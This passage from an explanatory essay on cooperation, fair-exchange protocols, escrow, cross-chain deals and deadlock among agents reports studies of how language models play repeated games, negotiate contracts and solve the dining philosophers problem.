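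The third rule, win-stay lose-shift, repeats its last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. It therefore cooperates if both players made the same move last time and defects if they made different moves. After the merchant's mistake, both would defect in trade 3 and cooperate in trade 4. Two players who both open with defection would also cooperate in the second round.

Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated evolving populations of error-prone strategies in 1993. Populations reached steady cooperation in 90% of runs, and strategies close to win-stay lose-shift dominated in nearly 92% of those runs. One explanation for why these strategies did better than tit-for-tat is that tit-for-tat lets unconditional cooperators multiply, and defectors then exploit them.

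However, win-stay lose-shift is a poor choice for the $10 trade. A buyer using it would cooperate with a constant defector every other time, so a merchant who never ships would average $5 per trade, five times what he would earn honestly.

| Rule used by both traders | Joint loss after one mistake by the merchant | Customer's average loss per trade to a merchant who never ships, after the first trade |
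|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | $1 per trade until another mistake | $0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, forgiving 1 in 11 | About $12 | $0.91 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | $2 | $0 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | $4 | $5 |

Two sensible rules can also work badly together. If the customer plays win-stay lose-shift and the merchant plays tit-for-tat, one mistake can lock them into a cycle of three trades: he ships unpaid, then both defect, then she pays and receives nothing. Each gains $1 over the three trades instead of the $3 each would gain by cooperating.

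An agent can instead detect a deadlock and break it. Omega Tit for Tat, one of the two top-scoring programs in the anniversary tournament, tracks how long it and its partner have taken turns defecting, and after too long it cooperates one extra time to break the cycle. It also keeps a count that rises when its partner seems random or repeatedly exploits it, and it defects permanently once the count passes a set limit. This limit makes the extra cooperation less risky.

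### Reputation among strangers

Direct reciprocity cannot help a customer who will never meet the merchant again. She can still refuse to trade with him if she knows he cheated others, but that information may come from people who have reasons to lie.

Sen (2002), in *Believing others*, simulated this with 100 agents that each had to deliver 500 packages from a depot. An agent could ask another to carry a package for it, which often cost the helper less than it saved the agent that asked. Selfish agents asked for help but never gave any. Reciprocators helped with probability

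1/(1 + exp((*C* − β*A* − *B*)/τ)).

*C* is the cost of helping, *A* is the average cost of the helper's own tasks, and *B* is the balance of past favours, which is what the helper has saved through the other agent's help minus what it has spent helping that agent. The constant τ sets how sharply the probability changes. The constant β sets how much an agent will spend on helping others before anyone has helped it.

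When β was 0.5, reciprocators finished their work faster than selfish agents unless about 80% of the group was selfish. When β was 2, reciprocators started more partnerships, but selfish agents did better than them in every mixture.

Sharing information seemed to solve this when all agents reported honestly. Reciprocators added up the balances that all other agents reported, identified the selfish ones early, and mostly stopped helping them. Sen then let the selfish agents lie. If each liar separately spread bad reports about agents that had helped it, the reciprocators coped until liars made up about half the group. Beyond that, the false reports outweighed the reciprocators' good experiences of one another, so the reciprocators stopped helping each other and did all their own work.

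Liars who also praised one another did more damage. They overwhelmed the reciprocators once the liars exceeded 20% of the group. Reciprocators did about 75% more work than if they had never helped anyone, while the liars could cut theirs by about half.

Sen's remedy was to count only the reports of agents that had given more help than they had received. With the group split evenly between reciprocators and colluding liars, reciprocators then took about 1,630 units of time and liars about 1,944, against about 2,000 for an agent working alone. The remedy needs time to work, so liars still did slightly better when each agent had only a few dozen packages, and in a group of 500, where each liar could exploit many reciprocators once. It also assumes that helpful agents tell the truth, though Sen notes that one might falsely criticize a good partner to keep that partner's help for itself.

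### A few agents who never change

Even accurate information about a partner's past may not be enough to sustain cooperation. In *Observations on Cooperation*, Heller and Mohlin (2017) analysed a very large population in which strangers meet at random to play a prisoner's dilemma, and each sees a few of the partner's past actions. When they added a tiny share of agents committed to fixed behaviour, whether from confusion, unusual tastes or wrong beliefs about others, two mechanisms that earlier theorists had proposed for sustaining cooperation failed.

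One of these mechanisms is contagion. Each agent cooperates until another defects against it, and then defects against everyone. Agents keep cooperating because a single defection could spread through the group. But if even one agent always defects, the others must assume that defection is already spreading, so they have no reason to go on cooperating.

The other mechanism keeps agents indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so they are willing to reward partners with good records and punish those with bad ones. Once some agents have fixed habits, a bad record also helps predict what a partner will do next. In most games, this information makes one action better than the other, so agents are no longer indifferent.

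Whether cooperation survives depends on which partners an agent gains most by defecting against. Suppose each agent's payoff is 1 from mutual cooperation and 0 from mutual defection. Let *g* be the extra gain from defecting against a cooperator and *l* the extra gain from defecting against a defector. If *g* is larger than *l*, agents gain most by cheating partners with good records. Heller and Mohlin prove that general defection is then the only stable outcome when agents respond only to what they see of a partner's record.

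If *l* is larger than *g* and each agent sees at least two of a partner's past actions, cooperation can last. Everyone cooperates after seeing no defections and defects after seeing two or more. After seeing exactly one, some agents defect and others cooperate. Some punishment of single defections is needed to deter occasional cheating, but if everyone punished them, each defection would provoke at least two more on average and cooperation would collapse. In an example with *g* = 1, *l* = 3 and two observed actions, one agent in six punishes a single defection. Each defection then provokes about a third of another on average, so the retaliation dies out.

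The $10 trade is on the border because *g* and *l* are equal for each player, at 10 for the customer and 9 for the merchant. The model gives both players the same payoffs, so it fits the trade only roughly. On the border, cooperation is possible but not evolutionarily stable, which means a small group that switches to another rule will not necessarily do worse than everyone else.

Cooperation can also break down because of what the records leave out. To deter a player with the customer's payoffs, each of her defections must provoke, on average, at least *g*/(*l* + 1), or 10/11, of a later defection against her. If a website shows only that a trade ended in a dispute, because nobody can tell who was at fault, each dispute damages two reputations and provokes about 1.8 later defections. Disputes then multiply until cooperation breaks down. Heller and Mohlin show that this happens whenever *g*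 is greater than (*l* + 1)/2. In such games, showing what both sides did does not solve the problem either.

Cooperation can survive in every prisoner's dilemma if the record agents see of a partner covers only its behaviour towards those who cooperated. Punishing a defector then does not appear on the punisher's record. In the $10 trade, a review site could count a merchant's failure to ship only when the customer had paid. The site would need a reliable way to confirm payment.

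### Do language models forgive?

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, tested GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 70B and two older OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. In their ten-round prisoner's dilemma, each player received 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, that player received 10 and the other received nothing. When a scripted partner defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine, GPT-4 never cooperated with it again. GPT-4 remained unforgiving under most changes of wording.

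GPT-4 may have kept defecting more to earn points than to retaliate. Defecting against a partner that kept cooperating earned it 10 points a round, compared with 8 for mutual cooperation, though it reduced the pair's combined total from 16 to 10. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance that the partner would defect only once, it defected in every round. The number of rounds was also known, which makes defection the equilibrium.

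*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports how often newer models cooperated after a partner had cooperated (*a*) and after it had defected (*b*). The last column below shows how often two copies of a model would cooperate in the long run if each cooperated at these fixed rates, calculated as *b*/(1 − *a* + *b*).

| Model | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Long-run cooperation between two copies (calculated) |
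|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.7% | 4.1% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 11% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | 5% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 70.7% | 7.4% | 20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 5.1% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 67.2% | 18.3% | 36% |

GPT-4o defects against cooperative partners far more often than Opus 4.6 does, but their calculated results are nearly the same because GPT-4o forgives more. If Opus forgave one defection in three, its result would rise from 38% to 82%. The calculation is only a rough guide to real play because the rates are averages, and a model that rarely forgives may have met partners who didn't deserve forgiveness. Also, two models that never happened to defect first would cooperate throughout.

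Akata and colleagues found two ways to make GPT-4 more cooperative. GPT-4 and human players jointly cooperated more often when GPT-4 was asked to predict the other player's move before choosing its own. GPT-4 also cooperated again after a defection when it was told that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, as people do when told the same thing. A dishonest partner could exploit this by describing deliberate defections as mistakes.

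## When do agents need a third party, a deposit or a deadline?

Reciprocity doesn't protect a customer who trades once with a merchant she will never meet again, unless other people hear how he treated her. She could try to make the payment and the delivery happen at the same moment, so that neither side goes first. But Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner point out in *Fair Exchange* that true simultaneity is impossible on a computer network. Sending a file or a payment takes time, and either side can break off partway.

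### The last message

Suppose the merchant sells a digital file to a buyer, and they exchange messages until the buyer has the file and the merchant has the buyer's signed payment order. The exchange is fair if both the file and the payment order change hands or neither does, even when one party stops early.

If a customer and a merchant trade a file for money using a fixed number of messages, one of them sends the last message. If it is the customer, she must already have the file, because she receives nothing afterwards. If the merchant needs her message before he can collect the money, she can withhold it and keep the file without paying. If he doesn't need it, they can leave it out, and the message before it becomes the last. The same reasoning applies to that message and to every earlier one. So either some message gives its sender a chance to cheat, or they need no messages and nothing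 has changed hands.

Shimon Even and Yacov Yacobi proved this kind of result for signed contracts in 1980. Pagnia and Gärtner proved a more general one in 1999. They showed that if two parties could always exchange fairly, they could also solve a problem of agreement between computers that is known to be insoluble when messages may take any length of time and a computer may stop. Both results concern what a protocol can guarantee regardless of what the parties want, so a customer may still choose to send the last message because she values her reputation.

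Protocols that use chance can come close to fairness. *A fair protocol for signing contracts* defines a protocol as fair if, once one party has the other's signature, the other party will get the first party's signature with probability close to 1. The paper's protocol still needs a judge, but the parties never call on the judge if both are honest. When called on, the judge rules by a simple calculation and keeps no record of earlier verdicts.

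### The price of a third party

The simplest third party is an escrow holder that checks the money and the goods before passing them on. The traders then don't have to trust each other, but they do have to trust the escrow holder, which might lose the goods or keep them.

Sandholm and Wang compare exchanges with no third party, exchanges that always use one, and exchanges that involve one only after a failure. Which of these can be safe depends on the kind of items, the cost of transferring them, the escrow fee and what each side would lose by defecting. In the $10 trade, suppose an escrow company charges 50 cents every time, while an arbitrator charges $3 but is needed in only one trade in twenty. The arbitrator then costs an average of 15 cents per trade.

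| Arrangement | What protects a customer who pays | Average cost per trade | Joint gain left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No third party | Cheating costs the merchant at least $9 | $0 | $2.00 |
| Escrow every time | The merchant gets the money only when the goods arrive | $0.50 | $1.50 |
| Arbitrator after a failure | The arbitrator can make the merchant deliver or pay | $0.15 | $1.85 |

The arbitrator is cheaper as long as fewer than one trade in six goes wrong. The traders gain nothing from escrow once its fee reaches $2. If the traders don't know each other's costs, they may disagree about which arrangement is cheapest, so Sandholm and Wang add a negotiation procedure in which neither side gains by misstating its costs.

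A deposit can make up the difference when a merchant would lose too little by cheating. If cheating would cost him only $6 in lost business, a $3 deposit that he forfeits if he doesn't ship brings the total to the necessary $9. A merchant with no reputation at all needs a deposit of $9, or $10 if the deposit holder can establish the truth in only nine cases out of ten. Tying up $10 for a month at 6% annual interest costs him 5 cents, much less than the escrow fee.

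But the customer could cheat the merchant by receiving the goods, claiming that they never came and asking for his $10 deposit. If the holder of the deposit can't tell who is lying, it has no good rule to follow. If it always believes her, she gets the goods for nothing, and if it always believes him, the deposit doesn't deter him from cheating. If it waits for them to agree, the money stays frozen.

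When a third party holds a customer's payment, a deadline stops the money being held indefinitely, but it favours one side. If the holder refunds the customer unless she confirms delivery within two weeks, she gains by saying nothing. If the holder pays the merchant unless she objects within two weeks, she can lose her money because she is ill or the parcel takes fifteen days. A deposit or escrow account therefore works best with independent evidence of delivery, such as a courier's receipt.

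### Calling for help only when something goes wrong

Most traders behave properly, so using a third party for every exchange is wasteful. *Fairness in Electronic Commerce* (Asokan, 1998) develops an "optimistic" approach, in which the parties trade directly and turn to a third party only if the exchange fails.

For this to work, the third party must be able to put things right after one side has vanished. A digital file makes that possible, because the merchant can put it within the third party's reach in advance:

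1. The merchant encrypts the file with a key, then encrypts that key so that only the third party can recover it. He signs the result and sends it to the customer, who can't yet open the file.
2. The customer pays.
3. The merchant sends her the key.
4. If he doesn't, she takes the encrypted key and proof of payment to the third party, which recovers the key for her.

The third party doesn't learn of the trade if the merchant is honest. If he takes the money and disappears, the third party gives the buyer the key, so she still gets the file. It should release the key only in exchange for the payment, since otherwise she could skip step 2 and get the key from the third party without paying.

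Asokan calls an item "generatable" if the third party can produce it in this way. Pagnia and colleagues distinguish a stronger form, in which the third party is sure to succeed, from a weaker one, in which it may only be able to prove that someone cheated. In the example, the merchant might have encrypted rubbish, and the customer wouldn't discover it until she had paid. The third party could then prove that he cheated but couldn't give her the file. The merchant can remove this danger by letting the third party check and store a copy beforehand, but this adds work for the third party on every file. For some items, including digital signatures, a cryptographic proof can show the customer that the encrypted item is the right one without revealing it.

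Physical goods aren't generatable. If the merchant disappears with a one-off painting, nobody can produce another, and the customer has to rely on compensation or the courts. Asokan calls an exchange strongly fair if the protocol itself guarantees fairness, and weakly fair if it only gives an honest party enough evidence to win a later dispute. Pagnia and colleagues divide fairness into seven levels.

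| Level | What an honest party can count on after the other cheats |
|---|---|
| F6 | The system delivers the item without the cheat's help |
| F5 | The system delivers it once the cheat cooperates, for example because the system can force him to |
| F4 | The system pays compensation instead |
| F3 | A court or other outside body obtains the item without the cheat's help |
| F2 | An outside body obtains it once the cheat gives in |
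| F1 | An outside body obtains compensation |
| F0 | Nothing |

For a $10 purchase, F3 and below are probably worth little, since a lawsuit would cost far more than the customer could recover. Pagnia and colleagues also note that it was unclear what evidence from such a protocol courts in most countries would accept.

The optimistic approach leaves the merchant waiting for payment after he sends his encrypted file in step 1. If messages can take any amount of time, he can't tell whether the customer has left or the payment is on its way. He could assume the trade is off and change his mind if the money comes. That assumption will eventually prove right or be corrected, but he never knows for certain that the trade is over. A deadline lets him move on, but it also cancels some good trades. If 95% of honest customers pay within a day, a one-day deadline loses the other 5%.

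Another remedy is to let the merchant ask the third party to cancel. The third party then accepts whichever reaches it first, his request to cancel or her request for the key, and refuses the other. Both traders get a definite answer, but they now depend on the third party replying.

### Two documents or none

Larger deals may have no third party that everyone trusts. *Distributed Commerce Transactions* (Ketchpel and Garcia-Molina) assumes only that each pair of traders can find an intermediary they both trust, and splits the deal into exchanges between pairs. Even if each exchange is safe on its own, there may be no safe way to start the deal as a whole.

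Their abstract mentions a customer who wants two documents and has no use for one alone, and a broker who buys a document and then finds that the customer has lost interest. To combine these cases, suppose documents X and Y cost the customer $10 each and are worth $22 to her as a pair. Each document has a different broker, who must first buy it from a publisher for $9. Let *pX* be the step in which the customer commits her payment for X to escrow, and *sX* the step in which the broker secures X from its publisher, with *pY* and *sY* the same for Y. As before, ≺ means "must come before".

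Neither broker will buy stock without a buyer, so *pX* ≺ *sX* and *pY* ≺ *sY*. The customer won't commit to one document until the other is certain, so *sY* ≺ *pX* and *sX* ≺ *pY*. Together these give

*pX* ≺ *sX* ≺ *pY* ≺ *sY* ≺ *pX*.

This is a wait cycle, and better escrow between the customer and either broker won't break it. X's intermediary knows nothing about Y, so it will release her $10 when X arrives. An intermediary trusted by all three could hold both payments until both documents had arrived, but there isn't one here. In 1996 Ketchpel and Garcia-Molina introduced sequencing graphs, diagrams of such requirements that can be used to test whether any safe order exists.

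An indemnity, a promise to cover someone's loss, can unblock this deal. Y's broker places $10 with the intermediary it shares with the customer. If the customer buys X and commits her payment for Y, but Y doesn't arrive, she gets back that payment and receives the $10. At worst, she has a useless document that cost her nothing. She can therefore drop the requirement *sY* ≺ *pX*, and the deal can proceed in the order *pX*, *sX*, *pY*, *sY*.

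The risk has moved to Y's broker, which earns $1 if the publisher supplies the document and loses $10 if it doesn't. The broker should offer the indemnity only if it is at least 10/11, or about 91%, sure that the publisher will supply the document. The customer needed to be just as sure before paying an unknown merchant first, but the broker probably knows its publisher much better than she does.

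The size of the indemnity depends on which document she buys first. If X cost $10 and Y cost $30, buying X first would still need an indemnity of only $10, because she would have spent only that much on a useless document. Buying Y first would need an indemnity of $30 from X's broker.

In *A sound and complete algorithm for distributed commerce transactions*, Ketchpel and Garcia-Molina (1999) describe an algorithm that lets the agents search for a safe order themselves. The algorithm never produces an unsafe order, and it finds a safe one whenever one exists. It can also account for pairs of agents who trust each other enough to deal directly, which removes some of the requirements. They also warn that deadlines add to the risk, since goods that arrive too late may be as bad for the buyer as no goods.

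### Locked tickets

Programs can now hold assets in escrow without a company to run the account. *Cross-chain Deals and Adversarial Commerce* (Herlihy, Liskov and Shrira, 2019) studies deals across several blockchains, which are public records that many computers keep jointly so that no one party can alter them. In its example, a broker wants to buy two tickets from a theatre owner for 100 coins and sell them to a playgoer for 101. One blockchain records who owns the tickets and another records who owns the coins, and an escrow program on either blockchain can't read the other.

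The owner puts his tickets in escrow and the playgoer puts in her 101 coins. While everything remains in escrow, the parties provisionally transfer the tickets from owner to broker to playgoer, and the coins in the other direction. Each party checks what it would receive and votes on whether to complete the deal. If a program receives all three votes by the deadline, it makes the transfers final. Otherwise, it returns the tickets to the owner and the coins to the playgoer. This lets the broker sell the tickets without buying them first.

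Herlihy and colleagues set three requirements:

- **Safety:** everyone who follows the rules ends up with an acceptable result, such as the whole deal or no deal.
- **Weak liveness:** nobody who follows the rules has assets locked up for ever.
- **Strong liveness:** if everyone follows the rules and wants the deal, it goes through.

A deal can be completed in part, unlike a transaction under the two-phase commit used for databases, because a party that breaks the rules can always prevent an all-or-nothing outcome. For example, a broker whose computer has a virus might complete her trade with one client and drop the other. The first client gets what she paid for, the second gets his coins back, and the broker bears the loss.

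If both programs stop accepting votes at noon, the broker can vote on the coin blockchain one second before. That releases the coins to the owner, but the playgoer has no time to copy the vote to the ticket blockchain, so the owner gets his tickets back too. Giving the ticket program a later deadline lets the playgoer copy the vote. But the broker could then vote on the ticket blockchain after the coin deadline, so that the playgoer gets the tickets and the coins. To prevent both outcomes, each deadline would have to be later than the other, which is impossible.

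Herlihy and colleagues solve this by making a vote's deadline depend on how many parties have signed it. Let Δ be the longest time that a party needs to notice a vote on one blockchain and copy it to another. The voter signs the vote, each party that forwards it adds a signature, and a program accepts a vote with *k* signatures until *k*Δ after voting begins. A party that sees a vote arrive in time therefore has at least another Δ to sign and forward it. If Δ is one day, the programs accept a vote directly from the voter during the first day, and a vote forwarded by both other parties during the first three days. With *N* parties, the programs return the assets after *N*Δ at the latest.

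A party can exploit that wait. The playgoer can put her 101 coins in escrow, withhold her vote and look for something cheaper. If she finds similar tickets for 91 coins, she can let the deadline pass, take back her money and buy those instead, saving 10 coins. If prices rise, she votes and gets her tickets at the old price. In effect she has a free option to buy, and the theatre owner can't sell to anyone else while she decides. If the play opens in two days, the escrow lasts three and she never votes, he gets the tickets back after the performance, but the protocol still counts as safe because it returned what he put in.

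A shorter Δ would reduce this loss but increase the risk of another. Suppose the owner gets the other two votes and collects the coins while an attack keeps the broker and the playgoer offline. If they can't copy his vote to the ticket blockchain in time, he gets the tickets back as well. Herlihy and colleagues therefore want Δ to be long enough to make such an attack very expensive, and mention services that watch the blockchain for people who are offline. A deposit forfeited by anyone who doesn't vote would discourage the playgoer from waiting for a better price. It would also penalise her for refusing the wrong seats, unless the program could distinguish between these two reasons for not voting.

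Their other protocol has no fixed deadline. All parties record their votes on one shared blockchain, and anyone tired of waiting can vote to abort. The deal goes through if everyone votes for it before anyone votes to abort. This works even when messages face long delays, but everyone has to use the same record. Herlihy and colleagues sketch a proof that any protocol able to cope with such delays needs a shared record. If the deal could be settled on one blockchain and cancelled on another, nobody could establish which had happened first.

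### Three agents who guard one another's trades

An agent that trades with the others can also serve as their third party. *Pessimism of the Will, Optimism of the Intellect* (Brice, Raskin and colleagues, 2024) describes three agents, Alice, Bob and Charlie, who each have an endless series of items to exchange with the other two. When two of them trade, the third acts as intermediary.

Brice and colleagues call a protocol safe if no alliance can wrong another agent without also wronging one of its own members. They assume that agents may be malicious, meaning that they will harm others, but only when this does not set back their own goals. For example, if Charlie helped Alice cheat Bob, Bob would stop trading with both of them. Charlie would lose a trading partner and gain nothing, so a rational Charlie refuses.

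That leaves out bribes. Suppose each pair makes one $10 trade per round, worth $1 to each side, with continuation probability *c*. Alice can save $9 by not delivering to Bob if Charlie covers for her. Alice and Charlie would each lose *c*/(1 − *c*) dollars of expected future gains from Bob, so no bribe can leave both of them better off if

2*c*/(1 − *c*) ≥ 9, that is, if *c* ≥ 9/11, or about 82%.

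Without an intermediary, the merchant's threshold was 90%. The ring doesn't need as durable a relationship as two agents on their own do, because a cheat must compensate an accomplice.

An intermediary with nothing to lose does not protect agents against cheating. Brice and colleagues model the communication network as an agent that nobody can wrong, so it may help anyone to cheat. A ride-sharing company does have something to lose, because drivers and passengers would leave if they found it dishonest.

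### Contracts, mediators and reputation among language models

In theory, all these arrangements can support cooperation, but the theory does not show which ones agents will use well. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several of them using the same language models and games. They told each model to maximise its own points.

| Game | Choice | Why selfish players do badly |
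|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Pay 1 point to give the other player 2 | Keeping the point is always better for oneself |
| Traveller's dilemma | Name a price from $2 to $5; both receive the lower price, with $2 moved from the higher bidder to the lower | Each gains by undercutting the other, down to $2 |
| Trust game | One player decides whether to invest and the other, at the same time, whether to share the returns | The second player gains by not sharing, so the first doesn't invest |
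| Public goods game | Three players each decide whether to put 1 point in a pool that grows by half and is split equally | Each point returns only half a point to whoever paid it |

The researchers ran each game without support and then with four kinds of support. With repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and could see the last three rounds. In the two reputation versions, players got a new partner every round. One version showed them that partner's recent games. The other also showed the recent games of the partner's earlier partners, of those players' partners, and so on.

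Under mediation, a player can let a third party, the mediator, choose its move. A good mediator for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. Delegating is then at least as good as defecting, whatever the other player does. It works like the conditional promise "I will if you will", but the players can't deadlock waiting for each other, because the mediator acts for both at once.

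A contract instead changed the payoffs by making one player give another points for certain moves. In this prisoner's dilemma, a player whose opponent cooperates gets 3 points for defecting and 2 for cooperating. If the contract makes the defector give the cooperator 2 points, the defector is left with 1. The players wrote the mediators and contracts themselves, voted on them and used the winning proposal.

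Tewolde and colleagues prove that, if repeated play is likely enough to continue, every arrangement except the simpler reputation version can sustain, in a subgame perfect equilibrium, any outcome that all players prefer to an equilibrium of the original game. They prove a weaker result for the simpler version. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium, so none of the arrangements forces anyone to cooperate.

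The results below are averaged over the four games and scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. "Own record" and "wider record" are the two reputation versions.

| Model | No support | Repetition | Own record | Wider record | Mediation | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
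| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.87 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, without reasoning | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.85 | 1.14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o | −0.13 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| **Average** | **0.07** | **0.59** | **0.32** | **0.23** | **0.70** | **0.80** |

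Contracts did best on average, though not for every model. A player can score above 1 by receiving contract payments or by exploiting a cooperator, so Gemini's high scores came partly from other players' losses. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice under contracts. It is uncertain whether mediation or repetition did better, since the reported margins are 0.08 for mediation and 0.14 for repetition.

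In most of the games, the models unanimously approved at least one mediator or contract 70–90% of the time, and they accepted the winning contract even more often. Mediation scored lower mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the winning mediator. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was the best move but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". One good proposal was often enough for the whole group, so a weak model could benefit from a contract written by a stronger one.

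The poor results for reputation are harder to explain. Many models defected in the first round, before anyone had a record. They also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history, so there was little reason to build a good reputation. More information made the results worse. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that players can read what each move will earn directly from a contract, but have to interpret a long history and guess what it predicts. He adds that the agents had no way to agree on a norm for judging one another's records, and that a different reputation system might do better.

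Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users kept switching to the models that earned more. The average score rose to 0.99 with repetition and to almost exactly 1 with mediation and contracts, but fell to 0.02 with no support. They could not run this test for reputation. The simulation changed only how common the six models were, so it doesn't show whether a new model designed to exploit the others would succeed. All six models date from 2025 or earlier.

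Contracts and mediators also had an advantage in these games that they lack in real trade, because the software carried out every payment and delegated move exactly, at no charge, and with a complete record of what each player had done. Repetition needs no such enforcement, so its score of 0.59 is more impressive than third place makes it look.

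## How do groups of agents become deadlocked, and what frees them?

Groups can deadlock even when nobody has a reason to cheat. Computer programs can deadlock when several need the same disks or files, a problem computer scientists have studied since the 1960s. Their remedies also apply to agents that hold back because they distrust each other, but some are riskier in that case.

### Four conditions for a deadlock

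The standard example comes from *Hierarchical Ordering of Sequential Processes* (1971) by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. Five philosophers sit around a table and alternately think and eat. Eating takes two forks, and each pair of neighbours shares one fork. Suppose each philosopher takes the left fork first and then the right. If all five get hungry at once, each picks up the left fork and waits for the right one, which a neighbour is holding, so nobody ever eats.

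Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani (1971), in *System Deadlocks*, list four conditions that must all hold for such a deadlock.

| Condition | Philosophers | Wary customer and merchant |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual exclusion | Only one philosopher can use a fork at a time | Not needed, because they aren't competing for anything |
| Holding while waiting | Each keeps one fork while waiting for another | Each keeps its own part of the deal while waiting for the other's |
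| No forced release | Nobody may take a fork from a neighbour's hand | Nobody can make either of them act |
| Circular wait | Each waits for the next, all the way round | She waits for him and he waits for her |

Three of the four conditions for deadlock also apply when the cause is distrust. Mutual exclusion does not, because distrustful agents withhold their own actions, not something that others are trying to use. For example, the o3 agents that withheld information could have sent it and kept their copies. Extra money or goods would not make either trader willing to go first, whereas a few spare forks would help the philosophers.

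Giving way also has different consequences. A philosopher who puts down a fork loses some time and can pick it up later, whereas a customer who pays first may lose $10.

To find a deadlock, Coffman and colleagues draw an arrow from each resource an agent holds to each resource it is waiting for. If there is only one of each resource and the first three conditions hold, a closed loop of arrows means a deadlock. A loop may be harmless if agents can substitute one resource for another. With a sixth fork in the middle of the table, one philosopher could eat and then put down two forks for the others. Similarly, the baker could accept a bank's guarantee instead of flour.

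Coffman and colleagues give a test for these harder cases. It finds an agent that could finish with what it already holds and what is free, assumes that this agent finishes and returns everything it holds, and repeats until no such agent remains. Any agents left are deadlocked.

### Preventing the circular wait

A fixed order removes the fourth condition. If the forks are numbered 1 to 5 and every philosopher must take the lower-numbered fork first, four of them still start on the left, but the one between forks 5 and 1 must start on the right. A philosopher who holds one fork can then wait only for a higher-numbered fork. The numbers rise along any chain of waiting philosophers, so the chain can never return to its start.

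A system can instead require each agent to take everything it needs at once, which removes the second condition but leaves resources idle until the agent uses them. Or it can require an agent that can't get its next resource to release what it already holds. Coffman and colleagues say this is convenient only if the agent can save its work and resume later. Releasing resources can also produce a livelock, where all five philosophers repeatedly pick up their left forks and put them down at the same time.

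Traders can use the same methods. Escrow resembles taking both forks at once, because nothing changes hands until both sides have deposited their part. A rule that customers always pay first is a fixed order. A fixed order has almost no drawback for the philosophers, but in a market this one makes every customer bear the whole risk.

The fixed order works because it treats one philosopher differently from the rest. In *On the Advantages of Free Choice*, Lehmann and Rabin show that if all the philosophers follow the same program, with no central control and no randomness, no program can guarantee that they avoid deadlock. Suppose they all start in the same state and always act at the same moment. They all make the same move each time, so their states always match. They can't all eat at once, so none of them ever eats.

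Random choices can break a deadlock by making agents act differently from one another. Suppose each philosopher tosses a coin to decide which fork to try first, and puts that fork down if the other is taken. When all five toss at once, the probability that they all choose the same side is only 1/16, and if they do, they can toss again. The grounded programs that occasionally cooperated outright also used chance to end a circle of waiting.

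Avoiding deadlock doesn't ensure that every agent gets a turn. In Dijkstra's own solution, a hungry philosopher may start eating once neither neighbour is eating. The group can never get stuck, but two philosophers who take turns eating could keep the one between them hungry forever. Dijkstra suggests adding a "very hungry" state to prevent this.

### A timeout can reward waiting

Once a deadlock has formed, at least one agent has to give way. A computer system can stop the deadlocked programs one by one until the rest can continue, and Coffman and colleagues describe a method for choosing which resources to take back with the least total disruption. Traders, unlike programs, would try to avoid being chosen to give way.

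Suppose a market has a rule that the customer must pay if neither side has acted within a day. Let *p* be the probability that she would pay after receiving the goods, and *w* what a day's delay costs the merchant. If an honest merchant ships at once, he expects *p* − 9(1 − *p*), or 10*p* − 9 dollars. If he waits, she has to pay first, and he makes 1 − *w* dollars with no risk. He therefore waits if

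*w* < 10(1 − *p*).

Even if an honest merchant thinks a buyer is 95% likely to pay, he will wait for her to pay first unless the delay costs him at least 50 cents. A dishonest merchant will also wait, as long as the delay costs him less than $10, and then keep her money without sending the goods.

The timeout ends the deadlock by exposing the customer to the loss she was trying to avoid. If she thinks the merchant is less than 91% reliable, she should stay out of this market. Choosing at random who goes first spreads the risk more fairly, but each side still prefers to wait for the draw, because a 50% chance of going second is safer than volunteering to go first. A timeout that cancels the trade exposes nobody to that loss, but it can also cancel good trades, as escrow deadlines can.

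### Language models as philosophers

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests language models on the dining philosophers problem. In each run, five copies of the same model play the philosophers and have 30 steps in which to eat. At every step, a philosopher can take the left fork, take the right fork, release its forks or wait. The standard instructions explain the danger of deadlock and ask the philosophers to maximise the group's meals and share them fairly. The researchers also tested agents that moved at random. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended in deadlock.

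| Agent | All act at once | One acts at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 13.3% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% | 60.0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70.0% | 25.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.0% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 had the lowest deadlock rate of the five models, but with only 20 runs, its rate was not statistically distinguishable from that of random play. Random agents rarely all do the same thing, which helps them avoid deadlock. GPT-5.2 still produced more meals than the random agents, about 0.45 per step compared with 0.30.

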